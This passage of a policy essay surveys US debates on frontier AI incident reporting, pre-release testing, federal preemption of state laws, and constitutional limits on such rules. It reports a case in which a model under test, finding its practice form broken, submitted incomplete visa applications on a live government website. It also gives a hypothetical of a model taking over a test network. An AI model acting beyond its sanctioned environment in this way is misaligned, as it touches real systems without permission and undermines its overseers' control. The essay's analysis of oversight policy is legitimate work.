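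Supporters of state laws tend to assume that large AI companies can easily afford to comply. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, calls the cost of regulation trivial for trillion-dollar companies and complains that opponents don't estimate it. A trivial cost is plausible for incident reports, but testing that delays a major release for a long time could be expensive even for a very rich company.

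### Support for incident reports

Incident reporting has supporters in both parties and in the White House. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

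The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. The visa applications hurt nobody, so California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report. The task force was therefore asking for more than SB 53 requires, although no general federal statute requires such reports.

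Eight months earlier, the White House had opposed HB 286, a Utah bill that would have required incident reports. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote the bill, which covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans, and safety incidents would have had to be reported to a state office within 15 days. On February 12, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

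HB 286 also included child protection plans for popular chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue, so the White House may have objected to something other than incident reports. Its broader policy suggests that it mainly objected to states making the rules. In a December 2025 executive order, the president had told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

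OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research organization GovAI. GovAI considers current reporting systems inadequate because they do not reliably lead to independent investigations. Companies that accept a duty to send a short report might resist a duty to let outsiders investigate, because an investigation would cost more and reveal more.

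### Disagreement over who should test

Several AI companies accept some form of outside testing, but they disagree about who should control it. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body that would review frontier models up to 30 days before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market. The AI companies would pay for the body, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats.

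The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI responded favorably, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead wants a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. Industry funding would save taxpayers money, but it could make the testers reluctant to fail the companies that pay them. A government agency would have to compete with those companies for the same experts.

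OpenAI's federal blueprint includes evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports and third-party audits, and would make some requirements a condition of selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important of these requirements rely on testing methods and other tools that nobody has developed yet. A law that imposed those requirements immediately could leave companies without a definite standard to meet.

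As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic accepts evaluators who work inside the company but makes further steps to slow development depend on the rest of the industry. A common argument for legislation is that a company that voluntarily delays a release may lose customers to one that does not.

Senator Cantwell has moved toward compulsory testing. In February 2026, she and Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a bill to develop voluntary standards and conduct tests (Sen. Todd Young's office, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, she argued at a hearing that federal experts must lead the testing of frontier models and rejected letting companies certify themselves, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Her October framework combines government testing with compulsory reports on dangerous hacking abilities,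 failed safeguards and loss of control, according to MeriTalk.

ARI also wants both duties. It would require developers to add adequate safeguards before releasing a model found dangerous in testing, and it would give officials a defined procedure for stopping a release. Fathom favors private verifiers, and its chief executive, quoted by Capitol Releases, wants them to compete for business and be held accountable for real-world results.

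Third-party audits may be easier to pass into law than government testing. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure and third-party audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, but he did not include government testing among the measures with that support.

### Preemption as the price of a federal law

The main bargain in Congress is to give developers one set of federal rules in exchange for new duties, which is how the FRONTIER Act's sponsors describe it in a July statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. A national rule would probably save developers only modest amounts on incident reporting, because California, New York and Illinois already use the same definition of an incident. It would help developers more by protecting them from stricter state laws in the future. A bill that lets states exceed the federal minimum,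 as Rep. Trahan now proposes, would remove most of that protection.

Some business groups want preemption before Congress agrees on any new duties. In January 2026, a coalition asked for temporary preemption of state AI laws while Congress developed a lasting framework (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter*, 2026). Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, support targeted rules but complain that many states are passing broad laws. The trade group NetChoice generally supported the June draft but told Roll Call that it objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

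The order matters because a temporary ban on state laws could expire before Congress agreed on anything to replace them, or Congress could keep extending it. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze in the June draft, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later unseated a Republican state senator.

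In Congress, too, members of both parties oppose preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Cantwell has been more open to a deal. She criticized the December 2025 executive order for "overly broad preemption" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025), but by March she had committed to developing a federal standard, according to *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026).

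| Party | Duties it accepts or wants | Position on state laws or control |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Obernolte | Audits and incident reports | One national standard |
| Rep. Trahan, since November | Audits and wider incident reports | A federal minimum that states may exceed |
| Sen. Cantwell | Government testing, audits and incident reports | A federal standard without overly broad preemption |
| White House | Voluntary testing and immediate incident reports | A light national standard |
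| Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Outside testing, voluntary at first | Control by an industry-funded body |
| Amodei of Anthropic | Government testing with a power to block releases | Control by a federal agency |
| ARI | Testing before release and independent checks | Narrow preemption, and only if the federal law is strong |

No deal was close in early December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports among the leading proposals, but found no agreement on preemption. The new Congress will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. According to Crowell & Moring, he wants federal safety standards, independent verification, and whistleblower protection.

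### Free speech and trade secrets

Any of these laws could be challenged in court. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, warned in March that an overly restrictive federal approach "may invite legal challenge", Broadband Breakfast reports. Requirements to report publicly, bans on release and demands for confidential data raise different legal problems.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that required online businesses to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The judges thought the state was probably forcing companies to give opinions on a disputed subject. A developer could make the same argument against a rule requiring it to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk.

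The usual reply is that governments have more freedom to require companies to disclose plain facts about their products, under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). That a model took over a test network in three of ten attempts is a fact, while a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable is closer to an opinion. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by asking companies for test results and leaving the conclusions to officials. Confidential incident reports are probably legally safer than public risk reports, since they mostly describe events and resemble the accident reports that companies in other industries already file.

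A developer could challenge a ban on release by claiming that publishing a model's weights is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But a year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government could likewise argue that a ban on releasing a model that breaks into computer networks targets what the model does. Weights are also harder to defend as expression than source code, since people cannot read them to learn the author's ideas.

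A law's exposure to legal challenge would still depend on its design. Representative Jayapal's plan, which would make developers wait for approval, would be the most exposed if it had no deadline or quick court review. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have deadlines, but courts generally could not review a provisional order while it was in force. Senator Warner's bill would be easier to defend because the NSA could not block a release.

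Trade secrets are a problem for both duties, but a much bigger one for testing. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets submitted to a regulator could count as property under the Constitution. The government might owe compensation if it disclosed secrets it had promised to keep confidential. A company that submitted data knowing that the government might disclose it had a much weaker claim. A statute that specifies what officials may do with a developer's information would therefore help both developers and the government.

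The cybersecurity act protects companies that report by exempting required reports from public disclosure and limiting their use in court, and Moran's bill has similar protections. These rules cannot stop a spy or a hacker. A stolen incident report might embarrass a developer or reveal a weakness, but stolen weights would give the thief the whole model. Officials could reduce the risk of the weights being stolen by testing models on the developer's own secure computers, but S. 2938 would let the Energy Department demand the weights.
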